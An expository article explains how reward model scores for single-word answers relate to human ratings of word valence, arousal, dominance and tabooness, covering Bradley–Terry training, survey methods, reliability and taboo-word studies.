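# Reward Model Word Scores and Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal and Taboo

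## What a reward model scores and what a word rating records

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward score, which is meant to estimate how much people would like that answer. AI developers train these models on choices that people or another AI system made between answers, then use the scores to adjust chatbots so that they give high-scoring answers more often. Psychologists ask people to rate single words for how pleasant, exciting or offensive they are, and the largest lists of ratings now cover tens of thousands of English words. Because an answer can be a single word, researchers can compare a word's reward score with its human ratings, although the two measure different things.

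In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten openly available reward models to score possible answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A small model that they label R-Gem-2B gave "love" a score of 4.34, almost seven standard deviations above its vocabulary average of about −5.3. People also rate the word highly. In *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, Mohammad (2018) had people compare 20,007 English terms by the happiness and pleasure they convey, and "love" tied with "happy" and "happily" for the top score, 1.000 on a scale from 0 to 1.

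The two numbers agree in this example, but they come from different tasks. Nobody asked Mohammad's raters what the greatest thing ever is, and the people who supply training data for reward models choose between answers instead of reporting how a word makes them feel.

### Learning from pairs of answers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. The preference data consists of many thousands of these marked pairs. Developers usually give labellers guidelines, which tend to mix several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the marks as ground truth, because labellers work under instructions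 and time pressure, may reasonably disagree, and may prefer a confident wrong answer.

Developers build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model, called the base model. This layer turns the base model's internal representation of the whole text into a single number. R-Gem-2B, for example, has Google's Gemma 2 as its base model. The reward model therefore starts with everything its base model learned about words from ordinary text, including a leaning towards "love" in some model families and "freedom" in others.

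Training then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. If the strength is written as $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward score, the probability that a labeller prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ for prompt $x$ becomes

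$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a probability close to 0 or 1.

R-Lla-3B, a second model in the study by Christian and colleagues, gave "freedom" 3.36 and "love" 2.28 on the "greatest thing" prompt. The gap is 1.08, and $\sigma(1.08)$ is about 0.75, so the formula predicts that labellers who saw both words as answers to that prompt would pick "freedom" about three times in four. This is somewhat of an extrapolation, since preference data presumably contain few one-word answers.

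During training, the loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y^-$ the one the labeller rejected. If the model scores the preferred answer 1.08 points higher, the loss is 0.29. If it scores the rejected answer higher by the same amount, the loss is 1.37, and the correction to the model's weights is larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation to a much messier process of human feedback.

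At no point does anyone tell the model that "love" is worth 4.34, or any other amount. The training objective contains only differences, and a constant added to every score drops out:

$$\big(r(x,a)+c\big) - \big(r(x,b)+c\big) = r(x,a) - r(x,b).$$

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives "freedom" 103.36 and "love" 102.28, but the predicted probability is still 0.75. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and note that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. Some developers shift the scores to average zero over the training data, but this choice of zero point is a convention.

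A reward score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the same model's scores for other answers to the same prompt. The order of those scores and the gaps between them carry information, but a score of zero does not mean "neutral", and a negative score does not mean "bad". In the experiment by Christian and colleagues, the average score over the vocabulary items shared by all ten models ranged from about −30 in one model to about +17 in another, which does not show that the first model rates words less favourably. The spread of the scores also differed enormously, so a one-point gap in one model need not correspond to a one-point gap in another. Comparisons across prompts are also unsafe. If "love" scores 4 under one prompt and 2 under another, the training data do not settle whether it is a better answer to the first.

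A reward model scores tokens, the units of a language model's vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, an emoji, a run of spaces or a piece of computer code. Gemma 2's vocabulary has roughly 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000. The word "love" has one entry in a psychologist's word list but corresponds to several tokens, because capitalised and uncapitalised forms are different tokens, as are forms with and without a space in front. In R-Lla-3B, "LOVE" scored 3.25, nearly a full point more than "love".

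### What people report about a word

Psychologists call average ratings of words on emotional scales "affective norms", and these usually cover three dimensions. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, told their raters to report "how you felt while reading each word", to work quickly and to go with their first reaction. Each dimension runs from 1 to 9 in the published list.

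Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. "Happiness" averaged 8.48 and "murder" 1.48. Arousal is how exciting or calming a word is, with "insanity" at 7.79 and "calm" at 1.67. Arousal has little to do with approval. For example, "lover" and "terrorism" scored almost the same, at 7.45 and 7.42. Dominance is how strongly a word suggests control or power. These raters reported their own feelings, and they gave "successful" 7.71 and "earthquake" 2.14, because an earthquake's power makes a person reading the word feel little control. Mohammad's raters instead judged which words they associated with being powerful or weak, a question more about the word than the reader.

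These dimensions come from work that the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues published in 1957. They had people rate words on many scales, such as good to bad, strong to weak and heavy to light, and then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions to explain how the ratings vary together. They found three main dimensions, which they named evaluation, potency and activity. James Russell later found three similar dimensions in emotion words. *The Words of Affectivity*, a study of Polish adjectives, matches evaluation to valence, activity to arousal and potency to dominance. In 1999 Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang produced a list of about a thousand English words rated on these dimensions. *Relations of social cognition with affective states* gives the example of "anger", which the list rates as unpleasant, high in arousal and in the middle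 for dominance. The dimensions may be less separate than the theory suggests, since Warriner and colleagues found that words that make people feel happy also tend to make them feel in control.

Tabooness, which is not one of Osgood's dimensions, is how offensive a rater thinks a word is to people in general, whereas offensiveness is how offensive the rater personally finds it. Someone who swears often may not be offended by "shit" but still know that other people are. A word can also have low valence without being taboo. "Shit" had the lowest valence in Mohammad's list, and "murder" was close to the lowest in the ratings by Warriner and colleagues, but newspapers routinely print "murder" in headlines. Average ratings hide more disagreement about taboo and sexual words than about most others. Warriner and colleagues found that swear words, taboo words and sexual terms were heavily over-represented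 among the words whose valence and arousal ratings varied more than their averages would predict, and they attributed this partly to differences between men and women.

### A word alone and an answer to a question

A word norm such as valence is a function of the word alone, $v(w)$. A reward score $r(x,w)$ also depends on the prompt $x$ that the word answers, so a word like "love" has no reward score without a prompt.

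Reversing the question shows most clearly that a reward model scores a word as an answer to a prompt. When Christian and colleagues changed "greatest" to "worst", the negative words received the higher scores. This is appropriate, because "murder" is a sensible reply to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" Its valence rating is 1.48 whichever prompt is used. A researcher who ran only the "worst" prompt and correlated the scores with valence might wrongly conclude that the reward model's values were reversed.

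Reversing the prompt also does not simply reverse the list. Noncommittal replies such as "depends" scored well under both the "best" and the "worst" prompt, presumably because labellers often favour an answer that admits a question is subjective. Many other tokens scored badly under both. The lowest-scoring token on R-Lla-3B's list for "greatest thing ever" was ".assertFalse", at −11.4. It is a fragment of program code that does not answer the prompt, but it is not distressing. A low reward score can therefore mean that a word is unpleasant, offensive or irrelevant, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

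Another difference is that the scale Warriner and colleagues gave their raters had a midpoint, 5, which meant neither happy nor sad. Reward scores have no such midpoint, for the reasons given above, so the two scales can be compared only by order or relative distance, not by level.

Word ratings could still reveal faults in a reward model, such as ranking "murder" above "happiness" as the greatest thing ever, without drawing on the model's own training data. But the expected pattern differs for valence, arousal and tabooness, so a single correlation with "emotion" would obscure it. For valence, scores should rise with pleasantness under a positive prompt and fall under a negative one. For arousal, there is no obvious prediction, because the greatest thing ever could be exciting or calm. If labellers have penalised offensive language wherever it appeared, taboo words should score poorly under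 both prompts.

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether reward scores follow these patterns.

- Surveys of people supply the ratings, and also show how far the raters agree with one another, which limits how well any model could match them.
- Researchers can score words with existing reward models. Christian and colleagues did so for every token in each vocabulary, a method they call exhaustive token search, and compared the results with sentiment lexicons, which are lists of words that experts have marked as positive or negative. A lexicon is a cruder thing than a survey norm, and a match with one is not automatically a match with the other.
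- Controlled training can show where a pattern comes from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained their own reward models on different base models while holding the preference data and the training settings fixed, which separates the influence of the labellers from that of the base model.
- The behaviour of finished language models shows whether the scores matter outside the laboratory. In the standard theory, which Rafailov and colleagues set out, training against a reward model multiplies the probability that the starting model gave an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A word with a splendid score can still be rare in the finished model's writing if the starting model hardly ever used it.

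## Surveys of how pleasant and arousing words are

Most of the ratings that a researcher could compare with reward scores come from three surveys. Bradley and Lang's Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), from 1999, covers 1,034 words. Warriner and colleagues extended it to 13,915 words in 2013. Mohammad's NRC (National Research Council Canada) VAD Lexicon had about 20,000 terms in 2018 and about 55,000 in 2025. All three surveys cover valence, arousal and dominance (VAD), but the researchers asked raters different questions, which alone could make a reward model match one list better than another.

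### From 1,034 words to 55,000

Bradley and Lang showed people single words without context. *Sentiment Analysis* (2013), a study of automatic methods for scoring words, therefore treats their average ratings as a gold standard. Each person rated every word on all three dimensions, using nine-point scales illustrated with cartoon figures. The published list gives the average and spread of the ratings for each word, with separate figures for men and women. A thousand words is plenty for a laboratory experiment that needs a few dozen pleasant and unpleasant words, but it covers very little of a reward model's vocabulary.

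Warriner and colleagues kept all but five of the ANEW words, which they lost to a programming error, leaving 1,029. They added about a thousand members of categories such as diseases, occupations and taboo words, and took the rest from a large collection of subtitles. They included only words that at least 70% of people in an earlier study knew, and only dictionary forms, so the list has "sing" but not "sang". Their raters were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Each rater judged about 350 words on one dimension. The first ten words showed the range to expect, such as "jail" to "free" for valence. The task took about 14 minutes, or 2.4 seconds a word, and most words received 18 to 30 ratings per dimension.

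The scale originally ran from 1 for happy to 9 for unhappy, which confused some people. In 9% of the completed lists, the ratings ran opposite to everyone else's, with "jail", for example, rated as very happy. Warriner and colleagues assumed that these raters had read the scale backwards and flipped their answers. They then removed lists that still had almost no correlation with the averages. About 95% of the valence ratings remained, compared with 89% for arousal and only 74% for dominance, which suggests that many people found dominance hard to judge. The final data came from 1,827 raters.

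For the first version of the NRC lexicon, Mohammad replaced the scale with best–worst scaling. Raters saw four words at a time and picked the most positive and the least positive. These two choices determine the order of five of the six pairs. If A is best and D is worst, only the order of B and C is unknown. Each word appeared in eight different sets of four, and at least six people judged each set, so each word received at least 48 judgements. The score is the share of times raters picked the word as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A word with 30 "best" votes and 3 "worst" votes out of 48 gets 0.56, or 0.78 after rescaling.

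A word scores 1.000 on this scale only if raters choose it every time they see it, as they must have done with "love" and "happy". People may still find one of the two more pleasant than the other. A word that appears in eight sets is compared with at most 24 others, so raters may never have compared "love" with "happy".

For version 2, Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, went back to a rating scale and asked people on Mechanical Turk to rate new terms from −3 to 3. Each term received about eight usable ratings. The new terms include words that have become more common since 2018, such as "quarantine" and "deepfake", and about 10,000 phrases. *Breaking Bad*, a later paper by Mohammad (2025), makes clear that the older entries were carried over from version 1, so the current lexicon combines two methods. Every word in the list by Warriner and colleagues is among the older entries, so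 a word-by-word comparison of the two lists compares a rating scale with best–worst choices, whichever version is used.

### Personal feelings and what most people would say

Warriner and colleagues wanted raters to report their own immediate feelings. Raters in the first NRC survey instead chose which word was associated with the most happiness, pleasure, satisfaction or hopefulness, which they could do without feeling anything. Version 2 relied even less on raters' own feelings, because they had to choose the answer "that most English speakers will agree with" and could look a word up in a dictionary first.

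Version 2 also defined valence more broadly. Mohammad's instructions list goodness, greatness, brilliance, superiority and health as positive feelings, along with pleasure and happiness. Negative feelings include insignificance and inferiority. This definition is much closer to the "greatest thing ever" prompt in the reward model experiments, so a word for something impressive but cheerless could score high on both. The new entries might therefore correlate more strongly with reward scores than older norms do, but part of that correlation would come from the shared idea of greatness and have little to do with pleasantness.

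People can hold an occupation in high esteem without finding the word for it especially pleasant. In the ratings by Warriner and colleagues, "lawyer", "dentist" and "manager" all had below-median valence, although they were among the best-paid jobs on the list. Raters might well have placed them higher if asked about brilliance or superiority.

The wording seems to matter most for dominance. Mohammad compared the 2018 scores with those of Warriner and colleagues on the 13,915 shared words and found correlations of .81 for valence, .62 for arousal and .33 for dominance. Words that people associate with power often don't make a reader feel powerful. Arousal and dominance correlate at −.18 in the older list and .30 in the newer one. Mohammad suspects that the earlier raters did not fully understand the difference between dominance and valence, which correlate at .72 in their answers. It is also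 possible that pleasant words made those raters feel more in control.

Valence ratings agree much more closely across word lists than arousal ratings do. Warriner and colleagues' English valence ratings correlated at .95 with ANEW's and at .92 with both Spanish and Portuguese ratings of translated words. For arousal, the correlations were .76 with ANEW, .69 with the Spanish ratings and .64 with the Portuguese. A researcher who finds that reward scores follow valence in one list can therefore reasonably expect a similar result in another, but a result about arousal or dominance may depend on the list.

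### Why the reliability figures differ

Researchers usually measure the quality of such ratings with split-half reliability. They randomly divide the raters of each word into two halves, average the ratings in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. The correlation would be 0 if raters answered at random and 1 if they agreed perfectly.

| Ratings | Terms | Answer format | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
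|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues | 13,915 | 1 to 9 | .914 | .689 | .770 |
| NRC version 1, same words | 13,915 | best and worst of four | .952 | .905 | .906 |
| NRC version 2, new entries | 35,162 | −3 to 3 | .99 | .98 | .96 |

The last row covers only the terms that Mohammad added in 2025, none of which Warriner and colleagues had rated. The second row is a fairer comparison with the first because both cover the same words. The improvement is modest for valence but very large for arousal.

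In 2018 Mohammad credited best–worst scaling with the improvement. People use rating scales inconsistently, and some favour one end or avoid the extremes, whereas choosing between four words leaves less room for such habits. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because version 2 went back to a rating scale, with only about eight answers per term, and its reported reliability was even higher.

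The number of raters does not help either, because it points the wrong way. The Spearman–Brown formula describes how reliability grows as more people contribute to an average. If two single raters correlate at $\rho$, the averages of two groups of $k$ raters should correlate at

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Version 2 had about four raters in each half. To reach a split-half reliability of .99 for valence, two individual raters would have to correlate at about .96. Warriner and colleagues had about ten raters in each half, and their reliability of .914 implies a correlation of at most .52 between individuals. For arousal, the corresponding correlations between individuals are about .92 for Version 2 and at most .18 for Warriner and colleagues.

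Some of this difference probably comes from the question, since two people who feel differently about "dentist" may still agree on what most English speakers would say. Mohammad's quality checks also pushed raters towards agreement. About 2% of the questions had answers fixed in advance, and on half of these, raters were corrected immediately if they answered wrongly. Mohammad excluded anyone who scored below 80% on the fixed questions and discarded all their ratings. Warriner and colleagues gave no such feedback and excluded people only for careless or nearly random answers.

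Such near-perfect agreement between individuals on a seven-point scale is still surprising. Mohammad notes that similar work on how strongly words suggest anxiety had reliabilities in the .80s. High reliability means only that a second group of raters, given the same instructions and checks, would produce nearly the same list. It does not make the NRC scores a better record of how words make people feel. Noisy ratings weaken any correlation with a reward model's scores, so a low correlation with the arousal ratings of Warriner and colleagues is weak evidence that the model's scores are unrelated to arousal.

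### Patterns that can mislead a comparison

Very pleasant and very unpleasant words tend to be exciting, while neutral words tend to be calm, so a plot of arousal against valence is U-shaped. In the data of Warriner and colleagues, arousal rises with valence among words with valence ratings above 6 (r = .27) and falls with valence among words rated below 4 (r = −.29). Over the whole list, these trends largely cancel, and the correlation is −.19. A straight line accounts for about 3% of the variation in arousal, and a curve accounts for 14%.

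If a reward model responded only to pleasantness, its scores would still have a slight negative correlation with arousal over the full list. The model would appear to favour exciting words if tested only on pleasant words, and calm words if tested only on unpleasant ones. Any claim about arousal therefore has to control for valence first, including the curved part of the relation between the two.

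Common words also tend to be pleasant. Warriner and colleagues found a correlation of .18 between valence and the logarithm of a word's frequency, and the most frequent words were rated about two points higher on the nine-point scale than the least frequent. An earlier study had described such correlations as small and specific to particular collections of text. Warriner and colleagues attribute the difference to their wider range of frequencies, since the earlier study used only the 5,000 most common words from each collection.

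Christian and colleagues found that reward models overvalue frequent tokens. Because common words tend to be rated as more pleasant, this alone could make a model's scores correlate positively with valence. But it could explain only a weak correlation. Log frequency correlates with valence at .18. If scores correlated with log frequency at .30 and had no other connection to valence, their correlation with valence would be about .30 × .18, or .05.

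Raters agreed more about strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant words than about neutral ones, so a model that reverses the order of two words near the middle of the valence scale has not necessarily made a mistake. For arousal, they agreed more about calm words than about exciting ones.

Much of the disagreement between groups of raters may be noise. Warriner and colleagues split their raters by gender, age and education, and the two sides' ratings correlated at .79 to .83 for valence, about .5 for arousal and about .6 for dominance. An average over half the raters is noisy even when the halves do not differ in outlook. Psychologists often use the Spearman–Brown formula to adjust a split-half correlation upwards, so that it describes the full set of raters. If the published split-half figures of .914 for valence, .689 for arousal and .770 for dominance include this adjustment, random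 halves of the raters correlated at about .84, .53 and .63, barely more than the demographic groups did.

Other results fit that reading. Warriner and colleagues tested each word for group differences at the 1% level, and most comparisons found a difference for fewer than 100 words, when chance alone would produce about 139. In Mohammad's 2018 survey, pairs of women agreed on 56.6% of their valence choices, pairs of men on 56.9%, and mixed pairs on 56.4%. Mohammad stresses that some of these gaps are statistically significant, but with more than a million pairs of answers, even a trivial gap will be significant.

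Men's and women's ratings differ most for sexual and taboo words, followed by words for weapons. Men generally rated all of these higher than women did for valence, arousal and dominance. The overall average for a sexual term can therefore fall between the two groups' averages and describe neither group well. A low reward model score for such a word may match women's ratings but not men's. Warriner and colleagues publish separate averages by gender and advise researchers to consider them for these topics.

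### Pleasure and motivation

In *Reward as a facet of word meaning*, Giurgea, Pexman and Binney (2025) set out to have people rate words directly for reward. Some neuroscientists divide reward into liking, the pleasure of getting something, and wanting, the drive to pursue it, so the researchers began with a pilot in which people rated 60 words for their association with pleasure and with motivation.

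In the pilot, pleasure ratings correlated at .93 with the valence ratings of Warriner and colleagues, even though the researchers had deliberately defined pleasure to include intellectual and social pleasures. They concluded that they were measuring valence again and dropped the pleasure question. Motivation correlated with valence at only .56, so they collected motivation ratings for the full list of 8,601 words. As a result, no large set of reward ratings separate from valence exists, and the pilot suggests that one would add little.

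In the motivation survey, 601 people rated how strongly each word's meaning was related to "a sense of desire to achieve or obtain a goal", from 1 to 7. They were told that unpleasant things count too, because a tornado can motivate a person to act. "Aspiration" scored highest at 6.68, and "freedom" scored 6.40. "Beige" and "bottle" were at the low end, and "goose" scored slightly higher. "Income" scored higher than "chocolate", which suggests that people were thinking of long-term goals more than treats. More motivating words tended to be more abstract (the correlation with concreteness was −.45) and, to a lesser extent, more arousing (.33).

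These ratings could help interpret a reward model that scores "freedom" above "love". Both words are pleasant, so valence alone may not explain the difference, but a model that favoured words for goals would also score "ambition" and "success" highly. A researcher would also have to control for concreteness, because abstract words are natural answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever.

### The lexicons that stood in for norms

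Christian and colleagues tested reward models against the emotional tone of words using two sentiment lexicons, AFINN-111 and BING, rather than any of these surveys. They describe both lexicons as the work of human experts. In *A new ANEW*, Nielsen (2011) explains that he alone scored all 2,477 AFINN entries, on a scale from −5 to +5.

Nielsen built AFINN to measure the mood of Twitter posts, at first those about the 2009 United Nations climate conference. He started with a set of obscene words and a few positive ones, and added more as he read tweets and browsed sources such as Urban Dictionary. Most entries have a score of +2 or −2, and 65% are negative. For the words that AFINN and ANEW share, the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of .81, which is respectable for scores set by one person. Nielsen also tested both lists on 1,000 tweets. AFINN did slightly better overall, but ANEW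 did slightly better when he used only the 299 words they had in common, so AFINN's advantage seems to come from its coverage of slang and swearing. Nielsen recommends ANEW for psychological research because several people had validated its scores.

Nielsen usually scored strong obscenities −4 or −5, so the bottom of the AFINN list mixes offensive words with unpleasant ones. A reward model that penalised swearing but otherwise didn't track pleasantness would still correlate with AFINN to some extent. Nielsen also left out ambiguous words such as "mean" and "patient", and words such as "surprise" that are exciting but could be good or bad. Only one entry, a phrase, has a score of zero. Most of the remaining words are clearly positive or negative, which makes them easier for a model to rank correctly than the full range of words in a survey, many of which are close to neutral.

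BING is coarser because it only marks each word as positive or negative. It can show whether a reward model scores positive words higher on average than negative ones, but not whether the model scores strongly positive words above mildly positive ones. Neither lexicon includes arousal ratings or a measure of how much people disagree about a word.

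## Surveys of taboo words

Psychologists have collected separate ratings of how taboo words are, because ratings of valence and arousal can't show which words people avoid. "Cancer" is an unpleasant and arousing word, but English speakers can say it to a doctor, a child or a television audience. Many would avoid saying "erection" in the same company, although it is much less unpleasant. A reward model that penalises taboo words and one that penalises unpleasant words would both give "shit" a low score, but only the second would also give "cancer" a low score. Researchers studying reward models need taboo ratings to tell the two apart.

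### What offends other people and what offends the rater

*Taboo, emotional valenced, and emotionally neutral word norms* (Janschewitz, 2008) reports ratings of 460 English words, 92 of them taboo, based on usable answers from 78 students. The students rated tabooness and personal offensiveness separately on nine-point scales. On average, they rated the taboo words lower for personal offensiveness than for tabooness.

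The students therefore thought these words would bother other people more than they bothered the students themselves. If the students were typical of the public, they overestimated how easily others take offence. But students may be harder to shock than most people, in which case their guess could be about right. Some may also have played down their own reactions to avoid seeming prudish.

Roest, Visser and Zeelenberg (2017) found a similar gap in *Dutch taboo norms*, for which 87 psychology students rated 672 words, including 202 taboo words, on seven-point scales. The taboo words averaged 3.59 for how taboo they are in general and 2.83 for how taboo they are to the rater. Religious and nonreligious students gave almost the same general ratings, 3.69 and 3.57, but their personal ratings were 3.41 and 2.68. The two groups seem to have agreed on the social rule but differed in how much they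 minded people breaking it. However, only 18 of the students were religious, and five of those never went to a place of worship.

It is less clear how closely the two kinds of rating correlate across words. The correlation is about .98 in the Dutch data, but *Taboo language across the globe* (Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 17 countries and found an average correlation of only .71 between tabooness and personal offensiveness.

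The studies' designs probably explain much of this difference. Each Dutch student gave both ratings side by side in a spreadsheet, and the list included hundreds of harmless words that scored close to 1 on both scales, which raises the correlation. Sulpizio and colleagues collected each rating in a separate session and calculated the correlation for taboo words alone. They also defined tabooness as how unacceptable a word is in most social situations. The Dutch definition, how much a word offends people in general, is closer to personal offence. In Sulpizio and colleagues' data, "sex" and "vagina" were the English words with the largest difference between the two ratings, because they offend few people but are out of place in some settings.

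Labellers who compare chatbot answers under a company's guidelines are probably judging something closer to tabooness, because the guidelines concern what users in general will accept. Tabooness is therefore the more natural rating to compare with reward scores, although labellers' own reactions presumably somewhat influence their judgments too.

### Why valence and arousal are not enough

Janschewitz proposed that taboo words are words with low valence and high arousal. The Dutch survey is a good test of this idea because the same group of students rated taboo words and other emotional words in one list. The table shows the average ratings, all on a scale from 1 to 7.

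| Type of word | Valence | Arousal | General taboo | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.79 | 3.87 | 3.59 | 3.13 |
| Unpleasant and exciting | 2.43 | 3.65 | 2.31 | 1.77 |
| Pleasant and exciting | 5.59 | 3.44 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Neutral | 4.14 | 2.39 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

The unpleasant, exciting words were slightly more unpleasant than the taboo words and nearly as exciting, but the students rated them much less taboo. Something besides valence and arousal must account for most of that gap. However, words for violence, such as "murder" and "slaughter", had fairly high taboo ratings even though the researchers had not chosen them as taboo words.

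The insult ratings distinguish taboo words that people use as insults from those they rarely use that way, such as "erection", "orgasm" and "sperm", which had high taboo ratings but low insult ratings. Nineteen words that scored at least 2 for tabooness had a valence above the midpoint of the scale, and most of these were sexual. No word that scored at least 2 for insult had a valence above the midpoint. A reward model trained to avoid abuse might therefore penalise insults but not "orgasm", while one trained to avoid anything unsuitable for an office might penalise both.

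Taboo words also complicate claims about arousal. Of the 371 Dutch words with a valence between 3 and 5, meaning neither clearly pleasant nor clearly unpleasant, only 68 had an arousal rating above 3, and 62 of those were taboo. A reward model that penalised taboo words could therefore appear to penalise high-arousal words in general, even after a researcher had controlled for valence.

In *Building the perfect curse word*, Reilly and colleagues (2020) looked for other properties that make a word taboo. According to the Psychonomic Society's summary, *Perfecting the profane*, 190 people on Mechanical Turk each rated how taboo about 500 words were on a scale from 1 to 9. The words came from a list of 1,194 that mixed taboo words with ordinary ones. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from 23 properties of each word's meaning and sound. They took valence and arousal from existing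 surveys and coded many of the other properties themselves.

Their final model explained 43% of the variance in tabooness, with arousal and valence contributing most. Words also tended to be more taboo if they referred to body parts, bodily acts, gender or disease, or if they contained many obstruents, consonants such as "k" and "t" that block the flow of air. Word length made no difference, which Temple University, where Reilly works, attributes partly to the long compound swear words on the list.

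A model that explains 43% of the variance makes predictions that correlate with the real ratings at about .66. Random disagreement between raters probably explains little of the remaining variance, because each word had about 80 ratings. Errors in the arousal and valence figures may explain some of it. Even so, researchers can't reconstruct tabooness from the large surveys of valence and arousal, so they have to use words that people have rated directly for tabooness.

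Response times also suggest that tabooness is separate from arousal and valence. In *Shock and awe*, Madan, Schafer and colleagues (2017) timed people as they decided whether letter strings were real words. People respond more slowly to taboo words in this task. The researchers found that tabooness and measures such as word frequency explained performance better than arousal, valence or personal offensiveness did.

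Comparisons that take their ratings from different surveys are less reliable. *EEG Based Decoding of the Perception and Regulation of Taboo Words*, a brain-recording experiment, took its ratings of 80 Italian taboo words from a database devoted to taboo words, and its ratings of 80 negative words from the Italian version of ANEW. The taboo words look much milder, with an average valence of 4.25 and an average arousal of 5.01, compared with 2.19 and 6.32 for the negative words.

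The other words on a list can affect how arousing people rate a word. Roest and colleagues compared Janschewitz's arousal ratings with ANEW's ratings of the same words. The taboo words averaged 4.39 in Janschewitz's survey and 5.47 in ANEW, and the neutral words averaged 1.66 in Janschewitz's survey and 3.91 in ANEW. Roest and colleagues suggest that rating a long series of obscenities dulls people's reactions. A researcher should therefore not combine arousal ratings from a taboo survey and a general one as if they were on the same scale.

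### Similarities and differences between countries

Sulpizio and colleagues collected taboo words by asking 1,046 people, who spoke 13 languages between them, to write down every one they could think of. In *Blue planet Cultures mapped through swear words*, Kassam (2025) reports that participants listed an average of 16 words each in the UK and Spain and 53 in Germany.

For each of their 18 samples, the researchers kept up to 252 of the words that several people had listed and added half as many ordinary words. New raters, aged 18 to 40, then saw six words at a time and picked the most and least taboo, offensive, pleasant or arousing. Mohammad used the same best–worst method for valence, but with four words in each set.

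Taboo words tended to be unpleasant (low in valence), high in arousal and rare in written text across the samples. On scales from 0 to 1, with the other properties held constant, predicted tabooness was 0.52 lower for the most pleasant word than for the least pleasant, and 0.50 higher for the most arousing word than for the least arousing. For personal offensiveness, the differences were 0.72 and 0.35. Personal offensiveness therefore depends more on valence than on arousal, while tabooness depends about equally on both.

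A statistical model that used these properties, plus concreteness and the age at which people learn a word, correctly classified 86% of words as taboo or ordinary. Calling every word taboo would have been right 66% of the time. The model's accuracy on samples not used to fit it ranged from 75% for Setswana, a language of southern Africa, to 93% for British English.

This result is compatible with the modest 43% that Reilly and colleagues reported, because the task was easier. Sulpizio and colleagues chose the ordinary words to represent everyday vocabulary, so the model seldom had to separate a taboo word from one like "cancer". Among words of medium-to-low valence and medium-to-high arousal, taboo and ordinary words still overlapped considerably. The role of concreteness is unsettled. Reilly and colleagues found that taboo words tend to be abstract, but in the larger survey, more concrete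 words had slightly higher tabooness ratings when the other properties were held constant.

Taboo words can be well known even if they are rarely written. Of the 491 English taboo expressions that also appear in a vocabulary survey, 86% were each known to more than 90% of speakers. How often people listed a taboo word was almost unrelated to how often it appears in written text (r = .03), and more strongly taboo words were listed more often but written less often. A language model learns mostly from text, so its training data contains fewer examples of these words than their familiarity would suggest. Reward models tend to overvalue frequent tokens, so a taboo word could receive a low score partly because it is rare. Comparisons between reward scores and tabooness therefore have to control for written frequency.

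Sexual words and slurs were among the most taboo or offensive words in most samples. Sexual words dominated in the East Asian, Slavic and Spanish-speaking samples, while slurs were especially prominent in English-speaking and Central European countries. The slurs mostly concerned race, gender and sexual orientation. Words for mental or physical disabilities also ranked high in most languages. Blasphemy reached the top 20 only in Italy. Dutch speakers also use the names of diseases as swear words, which a list translated from English would miss. Roest and colleagues counted the Dutch words for cancer and tuberculosis among their taboo words.

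English speakers in different countries don't fully agree about taboo words either. Sulpizio and colleagues compared ratings from Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and the United States and found correlations between countries above .65 for tabooness and above .70 for personal offensiveness. "Dick" was about equally taboo in all five countries but varied widely in offensiveness. A derogatory word for people with intellectual disabilities was more offensive but less taboo in the United States than in Canada or Australia. These scores are relative to the other words on each country's list, so some of the differences may come from differences in the lists.

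*Social acquisition context matters*, a study of responses to taboo words in native and foreign languages, found that American and British raters gave mostly comparable ratings. Both groups rated American and British taboo words as much more taboo than ordinary negative words.

### Taboo words that people find funny

Shafto and colleagues (2024) had 411 people aged 18 to 83 rate the same 264 words for tabooness, humour and arousal. Words rated more taboo tended to be rated funnier, and words rated more arousing tended to score higher on both tabooness and humour. Shafto, James and Abrams (2021) reported in an earlier conference abstract, *Older Adults Can Handle Funny S**T*, that such ratings vary with how strongly a person reacts emotionally. These reactions decline with age and depend on factors such as religiosity and political views.

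Labellers may reward a swear word in a joke and penalise it in a cover letter. Engelthaler and Hills (2017), in *Humor norms for 4,997 English words*, collected humour ratings from 821 people and found that existing norms, including those for valence and arousal, did not predict them well. Their list is much longer than any taboo survey, so it can help a researcher check whether humour explains a word's unexpectedly high reward model score.

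### Limits of the English ratings

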